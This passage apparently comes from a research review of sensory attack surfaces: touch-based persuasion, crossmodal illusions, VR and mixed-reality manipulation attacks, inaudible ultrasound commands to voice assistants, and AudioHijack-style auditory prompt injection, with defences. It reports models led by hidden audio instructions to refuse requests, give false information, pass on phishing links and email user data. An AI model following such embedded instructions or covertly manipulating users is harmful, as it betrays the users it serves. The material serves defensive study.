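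These averages are probably too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that researchers publish their successes more often than their failures. Participants also know whether they are being touched, so their expectations could affect the results. And a treatment that reduces pain or anxiety will not necessarily change what someone buys or believes.

### Heat and smell

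There is less evidence about heat. Hoffmann and Krämer describe an experiment by Nie, Park and colleagues in which people watched a horror film with a small robot. Some held its hand, which was either warm or cold, and the rest did not touch it. People who held the warm hand felt more friendship with the robot and trusted it more than the others did. They were also more afraid of it than people who had not touched it, perhaps because the warmth made it seem uncomfortably human.

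This experiment can't show how heat would affect people without the hand. Heat does pose a physical risk, because a heating element that feels pleasantly warm at first can burn skin if it stays in contact long enough.

The touch experiments give no reason to expect that a scent would make an AI system more persuasive. A scent dispenser could still cause other harm, because fragrance can trigger headaches or asthma in some people, including bystanders who never agreed to use the system.

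### How much harm touch could do

The experiments suggest that an AI system might misuse touch without injuring anyone, either by using vibration to steer purchases or discourage refusals, or by changing how calm or alert a person feels. Bartlett and colleagues cite a white paper in which people wearing a doppel prototype with a fast rhythm had fewer lapses of attention. These studies did not test whether such a rhythm could also make someone anxious enough to accept a bad offer.

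There are good reasons to doubt that the danger is great. People notice most haptic output, as they did with the alarming buzz and the robot's hand. Muscle stimulation is especially hard to miss. The University of Chicago paper *How to make electrical muscle stimulation feel natural to virtual reality users* describes volunteers laughing at the strange feeling of a machine moving their body. Many of the effects are also small or uncertain, and a phone's motor limits how strongly it can vibrate.

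People can notice a touch without noticing its influence. Those wearing doppel felt every beat but thought the device was measuring their blood pressure. Muscle stimulation may also come to feel less strange, because researchers are studying how to restore the user's sense of control. If they succeed, movements caused by the device will feel more like the user's own. Mueller and colleagues point out that even subtle movements caused by a computer can change whether people feel responsible for an action.

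The small effects also come from devices that could not learn from each user's responses, which an AI system might do. The doppel experiment set the rhythm once for each person, and the phones gave everyone the same buzz. None of these experiments tested a system that adapts touch to a person's reactions in order to persuade them. A related paper, *Sensed but Not Told* (November 2026), studies persuasion by a language model that adapts to measurements of the user's body without telling them. A smartwatch can take some of these measurements and also vibrate against the skin.

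The risk of physical injury depends much more on the hardware. A phone's vibration motor is too weak to injure anyone, but an exoskeleton could strain a joint, and muscle stimulation could make a hand move at the wrong moment. A level of stimulation that suits one person may also be too strong for another.

Limits on force or current are safest when built into the device itself, where they apply whatever command the AI sends. Ho and colleagues also constrain their model's instructions with knowledge of how the body moves. However, a cap on strength does not make every movement safe, since a mild contraction that opens the fingers is harmless at a desk but could be fatal to someone climbing a ladder.

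## Combined effects of sight, sound and touch

Most experiments on touch change one output at a time, but a headset or a robot can produce pictures, sound and vibration together. The brain merges signals from the eyes, ears and skin into one impression, so a sound can change what people see and a picture can change what they hear. Psychologists call this a crossmodal effect. A tester who watched a clip on mute and then listened to it with the screen covered would miss the effect, because it arises only when people see and hear the clip together.

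Adding a second output doesn't always strengthen the effect of the first. In Hadi and Valenzuela's smartwatch experiment, adding a beep to the vibration did not increase the number of steps people took.

### The McGurk effect

When a video shows a person's lips saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays the same person saying "ba", many viewers hear "da" or "tha". If they close their eyes, they hear "ba" again. McGurk and MacDonald described this illusion in 1976. About 98% of the adults and 80% of the preschool children in their study heard "da-da" when a voice said "ba-ba" and the lips said "ga-ga", according to the review *Visual Influences on Auditory Behavioral, Neural, and Perceptual Processes* (2021).

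Larger experiments have found the illusion less often. In *The McGurk effect is similar in native Mandarin Chinese and American English speakers*, Magnotti, Basu Mallick and colleagues (2025) tested 162 people in China and 145 in the United States with nine clips. The Chinese participants heard the new syllable 48% of the time and the Americans 44%. Some people in both groups never experienced the illusion, and others always did.

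The clips varied almost as much. The weakest produced the illusion on 14% of trials and the strongest on 83%. The same woman spoke in the weakest clip and the second strongest, saying different syllables. *The noisy encoding of disparity model predicts perception of the McGurk effect* (2024) reports an average rate of only 23% among 80 Japanese speakers, ranging from 3% to 78% across 15 clips. Someone who tried one clip on a dozen people could therefore conclude that the effect is rare or nearly universal, depending on the clip.

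McGurk and MacDonald reported that they kept experiencing the illusion even though they knew the sound and the lips did not match. The illusion also works with a man's voice and a woman's face. *The unity hypothesis revisited* (2023) reports an experiment with such clips, in which the number of illusions fell between the first and third blocks of trials in 34 cases, rose in 12 and stayed the same in 43. Experience may weaken the illusion for some people, but many don't get used to it.

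An AI avatar's lip movements and voice are both computer-generated. If they do not match, a viewer could hear a syllable that is in neither the audio file nor the transcript.

### An extra flash and a misplaced hand

Sound can also change what people see. In the sound-induced flash illusion, a disc flashes once while two beeps play, and people often see two flashes. In *Grey matter volume in early human visual cortex predicts proneness to the sound-induced flash illusion* (2012), participants experienced the illusion on 62% of such trials on average, but individual rates ranged from 2% to 100%. People who often saw the extra flash when the disc was in the upper half of their view also tended to see it often when the disc was in the lower half, so random guessing can't explain the differences between people.

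The illusion also works in reverse, so that one beep can make two flashes look like one. Researchers have also replicated the illusion with sight and touch (Keil, 2020, *Double Flash Illusions*).

Sight can change how an object feels to the touch. *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002) describes an earlier experiment in which people held a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular. The shape they perceived depended almost entirely on what they saw, an effect psychologists call visual capture. Sight and touch have nearly equal influence, however, on how rough a surface seems.

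A similar effect occurs with the position of a person's own hand. In *False Reality*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave ten volunteers a virtual-reality headset and slowly moved their virtual hands away from their real ones. They asked the volunteers to report anything unusual and gave a misplaced hand as an example. Only two of the ten noticed an offset of less than 9 centimetres. The other eight may have felt their hands where they saw them, or felt a small mismatch and ignored it.

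### How the brain weighs its senses

In these illusions, sight sometimes overrides another sense and sometimes gives way to it. The standard explanation is that the brain gives more weight to whichever sense is more reliable at the time. Ernst and Banks expressed this as a formula. Each sense gives an estimate with some random error, and σ is the standard deviation of that error, so a small σ means a reliable sense. The weight of sense i is

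w_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

The sum covers all the senses involved, so the weights add up to 1. The brain multiplies each sense's estimate by its weight and adds the results to get the combined estimate.

Suppose someone looks at a small block while holding it. Sight suggests a height of 55 mm with σ = 1, and touch suggests 50 mm with σ = 2. The weights are

sight: (1/1) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

touch: (1/4) ÷ (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2

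The person should perceive a block 54 mm high:

0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 = 54

Now blur the person's view so that σ for sight rises to 4. The weight of sight becomes (1/16) ÷ (1/16 + 1/4) = 0.2, the weight of touch becomes 0.8, and the same block should seem 51 mm high:

0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 50 = 51

Neither the picture's height nor the felt height has changed. The block seems 3 mm shorter only because the picture is less clear.

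Combining the senses also makes the estimate more precise. In the first case, the variance (σ²) of the combined estimate is (1 × 4) ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.8, so its σ is about 0.89, which is lower than the σ of either sense alone.

To test the formula, Ernst and Banks had people judge the height of a ridge that they saw through stereo glasses and felt through force-feedback devices on the thumb and index finger. The researchers first measured how well people could judge height with each sense alone. With touch, people could reliably detect a difference of about 8.5% of the ridge's height. With sight, they could detect a difference of about 4% when the picture was clear, but only about 20% when it was at its noisiest. These figures are proportional to σ, so the formula predicts how much weight sight should have:

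clear picture: 0.085² ÷ (0.085² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.82

noisiest picture: 0.085² ÷ (0.085² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.15

The researchers then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm, and people's judgments came close to the predictions. The amount of noise changed at random from trial to trial, and each ridge appeared for only a second, so people must have adjusted the weights within that second.

The same principle helps explain the other illusions. Hearing is usually better than sight at timing rapid events, which may be why beeps can change the number of flashes people see. For speech, the formula implies that people should rely more on lips when the voice is harder to hear. Magnotti and colleagues cite experiments in which background noise made the McGurk effect more common, and others in which it was more common among older adults and people with cochlear implants. Syllables can't be measured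 on a scale as lengths can, so this simple version of the model predicts the direction of the change but not which syllable people will hear.

A combination of outputs can affect the same person differently in a quiet office and on a noisy street. It can also affect a user with hearing loss more than it affects the young adults who take part in many experiments.

### When the senses stay separate

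The formula assumes that the two senses' errors are independent and that both senses measure the same thing. If someone looks at one cup while holding a larger one, averaging the two sizes would give the wrong answer for both.

Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005), in *The combination of vision and touch depends on spatial proximity*, tested how the brain avoids this mistake. Six people, two of them authors of the study, judged the distance between two parallel surfaces that they could see and feel. For each person, the researchers chose a viewing angle at which sight and touch were equally precise. Using both senses should help most in that situation, reducing the random error by about 29%:

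1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29

People came close to this improvement when the seen and felt surfaces were in the same place. The benefit faded as the researchers moved the surfaces apart, and at the largest separation, 9 centimetres, people did about as well as with one sense alone. The researchers had told people that what they saw and felt always came from the same object, but this was not enough to make them combine the two.

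The model may also fail when two senses disagree strongly. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, the seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%. Ernst and Banks suggest that with a larger conflict, the brain might largely ignore one sense instead of averaging the two.

### Imagined attacks in virtual reality

Virtual-reality headsets replace the user's view of the room, and designers already take advantage of the dominance of sight. In redirected walking, software slowly rotates the virtual scene so that users turn without realising it, which lets them explore a large virtual space while staying in a small room.

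Tseng, Khamis and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, examined how someone could misuse such techniques to injure a user. They held two workshops with eight researchers and designers, who came up with 19 scenarios. From these, Tseng and colleagues identified two main classes of attack. Puppetry attacks steer the user's body, and mismatching attacks exploit a difference between the virtual scene and the real room. They divided these classes into five types:

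- walking puppetry, which changes where the user walks
- arm-movement puppetry, which changes where the user reaches
- false positives, such as a virtual chair with no real chair beneath it
- false negatives, which hide a real object or sound
- swapping, which makes a real object or person look like something else

The scenarios contained 16 instances of physical harm, ranging from eye strain to death. Falls and punches were the most common. Tseng and colleagues also classified harm by whether the user causes or suffers it, and by whether the other party is a living thing. Their analysis includes the user's sense of control, because people who believe they chose a movement may blame themselves for an accident and be deceived the same way again. They excluded muscle stimulation and exoskeletons because users know these devices can move them.

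This evidence covers attacks that experts imagined and doesn't show what happens to users. Tseng and colleagues built two demonstration apps but did not test them on people, because someone could have been hurt. They say their method can't estimate how likely such attacks are. Their proposed safeguards include telling users about perceptual manipulation and asking for their consent, checking apps before they enter a store, and having the headset monitor the difference between real and displayed movement.

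### User studies in mixed reality

Mixed-reality headsets add virtual objects to the user's view of the real world. For *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks in Mixed Reality* (2023), Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested 21 people who believed they were helping to evaluate a headset. In one task, participants had to click a mouse when a red box on a real monitor turned green. When the headset placed a virtual green box over the red one, 15 of the 21 clicked too early. No one had clicked early while wearing the headset without virtual content.

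The illusion did not have to be perfect, since the virtual box was slightly transparent and misaligned with the real one. Six people clicked early when a virtual red box appeared over the real red one, perhaps because it startled them. Participants were also slower on later trials with no virtual box.

In a memory task, 12 people failed at a level where the headset played a distracting sound, compared with 2 at the same level in an earlier round without sound. Seven of the 20 people with usable interviews at first mistook a virtual sound, such as a ringing phone, for a real one. Fourteen at first attributed the strange pictures and sounds to glitches.

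In Cheng and colleagues' study, the manipulated round always came after the normal one. The normal round had no virtual content, and harmless virtual objects might have distracted people too. Misleading pictures and distracting sounds were tested in separate tasks, so the results don't show whether combining them would have had more effect, though the researchers suggest it might.

*Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a more convincing display, the Apple Vision Pro. Twenty-six people tried what they thought were ordinary apps for building with blocks, tidying a desk, shopping and finding their way.

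| Virtual content | Response | People (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of toy blocks | Mistook a copy for a real block at least once | 22 |
| Flowers covering a waste bin | Gave up on the task that needed the bin | 22 |
| Designs on otherwise identical products | Let the designs influence their choice | 22 or 23, depending on the product |
| Obstacles along a path | Walked around at least one | 23 |

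Only 3 of the 23 people who walked around an obstacle thought it was real. The others knew it was virtual but avoided it anyway, in some cases because it might have been hiding something. Many shoppers also recognised that a design was virtual but still took it into account. One said that "even a fake pattern provides a psychological boost". These high rates therefore measure how often virtual content changed behaviour, not how often it deceived people.

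Recognising that something was virtual could even cause a mistake. Eleven people realised the flowers on the bin were virtual but assumed the whole flowerpot was too, so they never looked for a real object underneath.

Wang and colleagues had no group that used the apps without manipulation. They argue that the baselines are obvious, since people should choose equally between identical products and walk straight along a clear path. That is reasonable for detecting a change in behaviour, but the shopping result does not show that mixed reality is especially persuasive, because printed designs might have influenced shoppers just as much.

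Touch was a more reliable check than sight. Some participants discovered that an object was virtual only when they tried to pick it up and felt nothing. No one suspected an attack at first. As in the earlier study, people tended to think the strange events were a software bug or part of the experiment.

### False Reality and a warning through touch

The attacks in those two studies were built into the apps. Jiang and colleagues studied attackers who cannot access the headset's software but disturb its sensors with physical signals from outside. The headset then misjudges how it or its controller is moving and shows the user a misleading scene. In the terms used for audio, this is an input attack that leads to a harmful output.

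The researchers tested five commercial devices and recruited 20 participants. In 15 trials on a clear floor, people walked an average of 0.6 metres past the safety boundary meant to keep them away from obstacles. The headset's warning failed because the boundary had shifted with the virtual scene. In another test, volunteers used a virtual-reality controller to guide a robotic arm, and the attack pushed the arm off course by an average of 0.63 metres. An operator who could see the arm might well notice such a large error. A third attack made the display shake, and 15 people rated their dizziness at an average of 1.67 on a scale from 0 to 3.

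Jiang and colleagues also tested a defence that uses touch. They added a small motor that vibrates more strongly when the headset's motion sensor registers faster movement along one axis. The motor stays mostly still in normal use. During an attack, the sensor registers movement that the user isn't making, and the unexpected vibration warns the user.

Five volunteers tried a headset without the vibration and then one with it. The researchers scored how quickly they reported a problem on a scale from 1, for not reporting it at all, to 4, for reporting it within ten seconds. The average score rose from 1.8 to 3.2. Ratings of how immersive the headset felt fell only from 2.8 to 2.6, which is a total of one point across the five people:

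(2.8 − 2.6) × 5 = 1

The result is promising but very uncertain. Everyone used the vibrating headset second, so they may have been quicker partly because they had already experienced the attack. Users might also learn to ignore the vibration if the headset gives too many false warnings, and a short test with five people can't show whether that would happen.

The same disturbed sensor drove both the motor and the display. The motor could still help users notice the problem, because they know whether they are moving, and a strong vibration while they stand still is harder to overlook than a slow drift in the scene.

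### Conflicting sight and sound in AI models

Some AI models take in a video with its soundtrack and answer questions about it in text. They also have trouble when the picture and sound conflict. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* (2025) describes tests in which researchers muted videos and asked models whether each video contained the sound of an object on screen. The models struggled to recognise that the sound was missing. When the researchers swapped in a different soundtrack, the models' answers mostly followed the picture.

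*Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) found the same preference for sight. The models understood sound much less well when the sound conflicted with the picture. Their answers closely resembled those of the vision models they were built from, which suggests that the bias comes from training and not from a limit in the design. If so, better training might reduce it.

This bias differs from the human illusions. Ernst and Banks found that people change how much they rely on each sense as the quality of the signals changes, while the tested models favoured the picture even when the sound carried the answer. Few researchers have compared models and people directly, according to *Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (2026), which tests human observers and the speech-recognition model AV-HuBERT on McGurk clips.

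The difference matters if a developer uses such a model to check clips before people see them. If a clip pairs one flash with two beeps, a model that relies on the picture might correctly report one flash, while many viewers would see two.

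## Commands that machines hear and people do not

A microphone responds to sound differently from a human ear, so a voice assistant can receive words that nobody in the room heard. Security researchers call such a sound an inaudible command. Some unwanted commands are audible. In the best-known public incidents, people heard and understood every word, and in some published attacks they heard the sound but took it for noise or music.

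### Broadcasts that woke home assistants

In January 2017 a television presenter in San Diego told viewers that a six-year-old girl had ordered a $162 dollhouse and four pounds of cookies through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Several Echo speakers in viewers' homes detected the name and began placing the same order, according to PhoneArena's *Burger King ad tries to get your Google Home to list the ingredients*.

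Burger King used the same effect deliberately that April. An actor in its television advertisement said, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" (Kell, 2017, *Burger King’s New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission*). Google Home speakers near a television then read aloud from the Whopper's Wikipedia page, where Burger King had recently put its own advertising copy. Pranksters added ingredients such as "rat and toenail clippings" to the page.

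Fortune (2017) reported that Google quickly stopped Burger King's advertisement from waking its speakers, but that Burger King broadcast slightly different versions later that evening which did wake them. Google's block may have recognised only the original recording. Google's own Super Bowl commercial had also set off voice-activated devices earlier.

The speakers responded because any voice could activate them with the wake phrase, including one on television. Viewers at least knew what had happened and could complain.

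### Sounds that people hear but do not understand

In 2015 and 2016, researchers showed that they could distort a spoken command so that people could not understand it but a speech recogniser could still identify it. Listeners heard a strange noise, so an alert device owner might have become suspicious.

In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands in songs. A listener hears music and has little reason to suspect an instruction. The method needs a song, though, and someone listening carefully in a quiet room may notice the added noise.

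### DolphinAttack

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, did away with the audible sound. They sent commands to voice assistants as ultrasound.

The attack exploits a small imperfection in microphones. A microphone's electrical signal should be proportional to the incoming sound, but a real microphone also adds some of the sound squared, so a sound s comes out as roughly A·s + B·s², where B is small. Squaring a sound creates new frequencies, including the differences between the frequencies already in it. Two ultrasonic tones 1,000 hertz apart therefore leave a weak trace at 1,000 hertz, which is within the range of speech. In the same way, ultrasound that carries the pattern of a spoken command can leave a trace of that command in the audible band. The device filters out the ultrasound, but the trace is in the same frequency range as ordinary speech and passes through to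 the speech recogniser. People nearby hear nothing because the trace first appears inside the microphone.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues tested inaudible commands on 16 devices and seven speech recognition systems, including Apple's Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice, Huawei's HiVoice, Microsoft's Cortana and Alexa. Nearly all of them carried out the commands. The researchers made an iPhone start a video call, switched a phone to airplane mode and manipulated an Audi's navigation system.

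The reach ranged from 2 centimetres with an iPhone 6 Plus to 175 centimetres with an iPhone 4s, and was 165 centimetres with an Amazon Echo. Different iPhone models running Siri gave very different results, while two phones of the same model behaved alike. The researchers concluded that success depended mainly on the audio hardware.

Noise also limited the attack. An Apple Watch carried out the inaudible command "turn on airplane mode" every time in simulated office noise, but only 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise. The shorter phrase "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time in street noise, since the recogniser had fewer words to get right.

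In 2017, an attacker needed special equipment within about 2 metres of the device, a fairly quiet place and a short command. The owner might also hear the device reply or see its screen light up. *POSTER: Inaudible Voice Commands*, a separate paper from the same period, reports successful attacks on an Android phone and an Amazon Echo from 2 to 3 metres away.

### Longer range and ordinary loudspeakers

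An attacker can't extend an attack's range simply by turning up the volume. Loudspeakers have the same imperfection as microphones, so a powerful ultrasonic signal makes the loudspeaker emit audible sound too, and bystanders may hear the command.

In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2018), Roy, Shen and colleagues designed a transmitter that kept this leakage 5 to 10 decibels below the threshold of hearing. It reached about 25 feet (7.6 metres), more than four times as far as DolphinAttack had reached with an Echo. The attack worked across a large room and from outside a house with open windows, but failed when the doors and windows were closed.

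The power of Roy and colleagues' amplifier set the 25-foot limit, so a stronger amplifier might reach further. They did not know whether more power would get the signal through glass or make it audible in some new way. A later paper, *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025), cites a reach of 19.8 metres for DolphinAttack.

These attacks all needed special transmitters. In *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)*, Xia, Chen and Xu showed that the victim's own loudspeaker could play the commands. They embedded the commands in the audio of an app, video or website, using sound near the upper limit of hearing, which many ordinary loudspeakers can play. In one version, a phone's loudspeaker plays a command to the assistant on the same phone, and in the other, a computer's loudspeaker plays a command to a different device in the room.

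Xia and colleagues count sound above 16,000 hertz as inaudible. This is a weaker claim than in DolphinAttack, where Zhang, Yan and colleagues avoided even the frequencies just below 20,000 hertz because children can hear them.

The weakness has persisted through several generations of hardware. Ning and colleagues reproduced three inaudible attacks and list all nine test devices as compatible with the attacks, including the iPhone 16 Pro, the Pixel 8 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. A more capable language model does not fix this, because the false command is already in the recording when the model receives it.

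### AudioHijack and current audio models

Native audio models introduced a weakness that does not depend on the microphone. They can treat instructions hidden in a recording as the user's own, a problem called auditory prompt injection. Chen and colleagues studied it in April 2026 with an attack called AudioHijack.

In this scenario, a user gives an assistant a recording and asks for something ordinary, such as a transcript of a meeting or the name of a song. An outsider has altered the recording but can't see or change the user's request, so the attack has to work whatever the user asks. The altered recording must also sound normal, because the user may listen to it.

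This is a harder task than a jailbreak, in which the attacker is the user and controls the whole request. Chen and colleagues tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to be unable to hear the audio
- refusing ordinary requests
- giving false information
- passing on a phishing link
- adopting a different identity
- using tools without permission

The tests covered 13 models. The average success rate was between 79% and 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour, on user requests that had not been used to prepare the audio. Rates were lower for SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%. Only three of the models could use tools, so the evidence on tool misuse is narrower than for the other five types.

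In a test with the smallest model, Gemma-3n, lengthening the recording from one minute to ten while keeping the altered part the same length also lowered the success rate from 97% to 58%.

The evidence that people would not notice the alteration is less direct. Chen and colleagues used software to measure how closely the altered recordings resembled clean ones, and the scores were good. But none of their experiments included human participants, so the results don't show how often a listener would become suspicious.

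They also attacked three commercial voice agents through the companies' programming interfaces: a version of Phi-4-Multimodal on Microsoft Azure, and Mistral AI's Voxtral Mini and Voxtral Small. The table shows how often each agent misbehaved as the attackers intended.

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing requests | 98% | 93% | 65% |
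| False information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Different identity | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Tool misuse | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The unauthorised actions included searching the web for sensitive topics, downloading a file from a source the attacker controlled and emailing the user's information to someone else. Chen and colleagues supplied the tools themselves, so the test showed that the agents would request these actions but did not show that any customer had lost data. They reported the weaknesses, with examples, to Microsoft and Mistral AI.

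The rates in the table probably overstate how often a new recording would work, because Chen and colleagues chose 50 recordings for each kind of misbehaviour that had already succeeded against a model on their own computers. They left tests of consumer devices and complete voice products for future work.

Most importantly, the attack assumes that the outsider knows the target model's design and parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. This is realistic for models that anyone can download, and companies sometimes release a model they also sell access to, or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues attacked Voxtral Small with audio they had prepared on the smaller Voxtral Mini, which processes sound in the same way, and the success rates were mostly lower. They say the attack does not yet transfer well between families of models, so their results don't show that AudioHijack would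 work on a model such as GPT-Live, whose parameters OpenAI keeps private.

Keeping a model's internals secret is not a complete defence. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attackers without access to the internals could still get several audio agents to follow instructions played over the user's speech.

### Blocking ultrasound at the microphone

The most direct defence against DolphinAttack is a microphone that responds less to ultrasound. The iPhone 6 Plus came close to this by accident. The attack could wake it from at most 2 centimetres away, and the phone did not recognise the commands that followed. Xia and colleagues traced this resistance to the phone's low-gain amplifier, which boosts the signal less than those in other phones. They don't recommend copying it, because low gain also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice.

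Ning and colleagues put a 3D-printed filter in front of the microphone. Its small cavities absorb ultrasound before it reaches the device, and it needs no power or software. The filter blocked every inaudible attack at the longest distances that earlier papers had reported, and at least 93% at half a metre. The devices still recognised all the ordinary commands in a test with synthetic speech and 20 volunteers.

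Each rate comes from 30 attempts, so 93% corresponds to 28 blocked attacks and two successes. That could still be too many if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time:

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52

An attacker half a metre away would be easier to spot, though, and the equipment for these attacks is often bulky.

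The attachment also blocked more than 96% of attacks that hide commands in audible sound, such as CommanderSong. It boosts some speech frequencies, which disrupts the finely tuned hidden signal but leaves ordinary speech intelligible. All of these results come from controlled tests, and owners would have to keep a piece of plastic attached to their phone or speaker.

### Detecting a false voice

Software can look for signs that a command arrived as ultrasound. Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on ten recordings and tested it on another 14. It identified all seven attacks and all seven genuine recordings, but seven attacks are too few to show that it is reliable. A classifier that missed 35% of attacks would still catch seven out of seven about 5% of the time:

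0.65^7 ≈ 0.05

Roy and colleagues provided much stronger evidence, using five hours of human commands and seven hours of attacks. Their detector looks for faint traces of speech at very low frequencies, where a human voice has almost no energy. The traces appear because the microphone's imperfection also multiplies the command by itself. The detector caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct. It still worked when the researchers tried to disguise the attacks, but they had no mathematical proof that a better disguise would fail.

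The detection method may not work equally well on every device. Ning and colleagues recorded one attack command 30 times on each of several newer devices and measured the three features they used to test the method. One feature differed by 81% between devices. As a result, the method mistook the attack for a genuine command on some phones, including the iPhone 14 Pro and the Pixel 8 Pro. They were promoting a rival defence, but their result is a good reason to test a detector on each type of microphone.

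Devices with several microphones can also detect inaudible commands by comparing how strongly each microphone receives the sound. Ultrasound fades faster than speech and bends less easily around objects, including a smart speaker's own body. The microphones facing the source therefore receive a strong signal and those behind receive a weak one, whereas ordinary speech reaches them all more evenly. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) used these differences to detect inaudible commands with 99% accuracy and to estimate the direction of an attack with about 98% accuracy.

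They tested two purpose-built prototypes, one with five microphones and one with three, because they could not record each microphone separately on commercial devices. Many smart speakers have all their microphones on the top surface, where the shadow may be less useful. Roy and colleagues had considered a similar method but dropped it after finding a way to defeat it. They also noted that some devices have only one or two microphones.

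Even 99% accuracy can mean regular false alarms. If a detector rejected 1% of genuine commands, a household that gave 20 commands a day would have one rejected about every five days:

20 × 0.01 = 0.2 a day

False alarms would be a minor nuisance if the device prompted the user to repeat the command, but they would soon annoy people if it shut down its assistant after every alarm.

### Separating recordings from instructions

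None of these ultrasound detectors addresses the cause of AudioHijack. A user who uploads a recording wants the model to analyse it and to take instructions only from the user's own words. But an audio model processes both together, and either can contain speech. Nothing in the model reliably prevents it from following commands in the recording.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways to restore the separation or at least detect when it had failed. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for two of these methods. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean recording. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

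| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Show the model examples of hidden instructions and how to ignore them | Attack success fell by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour |
| Ask the model whether its reply fits the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings |
| Filter or distort the audio and see whether the model's output changes | AUC below 0.6 |
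| Hide part of the audio from the model and see whether its output changes | AUC of 0.71 to 0.85 |
| Monitor which parts of the input the model relies on | Caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of alarms were correct |

The models were especially bad at detecting attacks that made them refuse a request or reply that they could not hear. These replies look like ordinary failures, whereas an unexpected phishing link is easier to recognise as suspicious.

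Monitoring the model's internal attention worked best because the altered audio drew an unusual share of attention away from the user's request. But when the attackers adapted to this defence, it caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. This check requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through a programming interface would depend on the provider to run it.

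### Checking the speaker and asking the user

A system could also refuse commands from unfamiliar voices. Some assistants already compare the wake phrase with the owner's voice, but Xia and colleagues knew of none that did the same for the command that follows. The check on the wake phrase can be weak as well. Zhang, Yan and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, and 35 of 89 other synthetic voices could still wake it:

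35 ÷ 89 ≈ 39%

That test used an iPhone 4S, so it says little about current voice checks. Modern voice cloning has made the attacker's task easier too.

Liu and colleagues built a defence that needs no stored sample of the owner's voice. It separates overlapping sounds and checks whether the instructions all come from the same speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks but raised more false alarms when many people were talking, as is common in a family kitchen or an open-plan office.

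Asking the user to confirm an action can limit the damage when detection fails. In one of the AudioHijack tests, the hidden instructions told the model to read the user's calendar and email the contents. The attack succeeded 95% of the time with Ultravox and 83% with Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% with Voxtral Mini, which often asked the user before sending the email.

Voxtral Mini asked for approval without being required to, but not every time. Software outside the model could require approval every time, however persuasive the hidden instructions were. The approval should also come through a route that the attacker's audio can't reach, such as ChatGPT's on-screen prompts. Confirmation does not stop a hijacked model from giving false information, and people who see too many prompts may approve them without reading.

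### When one system's output is another's input

All of these attacks target a system's input, but that input can be an AI system's output. The NUIT experiments are the clearest link to AI outputs because they used ordinary loudspeakers of the kind that play an assistant's voice. Similarly, if one AI system generates a podcast file and another summarises it, any instructions hidden in the podcast become part of the second system's input.

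A deployed AI system could emit a hidden command in several ways. Someone might tamper with its audio after the model generates it, or the model might repeat a signal from a recording it was asked to edit. The model might also produce such a signal itself, by chance or because its training rewarded doing so.

Researchers made the signals in all the published experiments described here, and none shows a deployed AI model emitting a hidden command unprompted.

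An accidental one seems unlikely. Many speech models generate 24,000 samples of sound a second, and digital audio can't represent frequencies above half its sample rate:

24,000 ÷ 2 = 12,000 hertz

A model with that limit can't produce the ultrasonic or near-ultrasonic signals in these attacks. An AudioHijack signal could fit within the limit, but Chen and colleagues had to tailor each one to its target through thousands of rounds of computation, so a model is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

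An audible accident is much more plausible. A voice model reading the news aloud could say another assistant's wake phrase, as the presenter in San Diego did. The phrase would appear in the transcript, but a reviewer would see nothing wrong unless they knew another device had been listening.

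## Data hidden in sound: watermarks, steganography and tracking beacons

Sound can carry inaudible commands that make a machine do something. It can also carry hidden data that a machine only reads, such as a number that identifies where a recording came from. The best-known example in AI-generated speech is the watermark, which companies add and want other people to find.

### SynthID and AudioSeal

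Google marks the speech of its Gemini voice models with a watermark called SynthID. In its launch announcement for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Google DeepMind says that all the model's audio carries it, and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* says the same of a speech synthesiser. Other companies have adopted SynthID too. The voice company ElevenLabs began using it in June 2026, starting with free users, according to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*

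Anyone can now check a recording for watermarks on Google's SynthID Detector website, which opened to the public on October 7, 2026. The site accepts audio, pictures and video, and recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It then adds the watermark to the map and converts the result back into sound. Its developer, Google DeepMind (2023), claims that people can't hear the watermark and that it survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. Outside researchers have mostly tested open systems, whose code they can run themselves.

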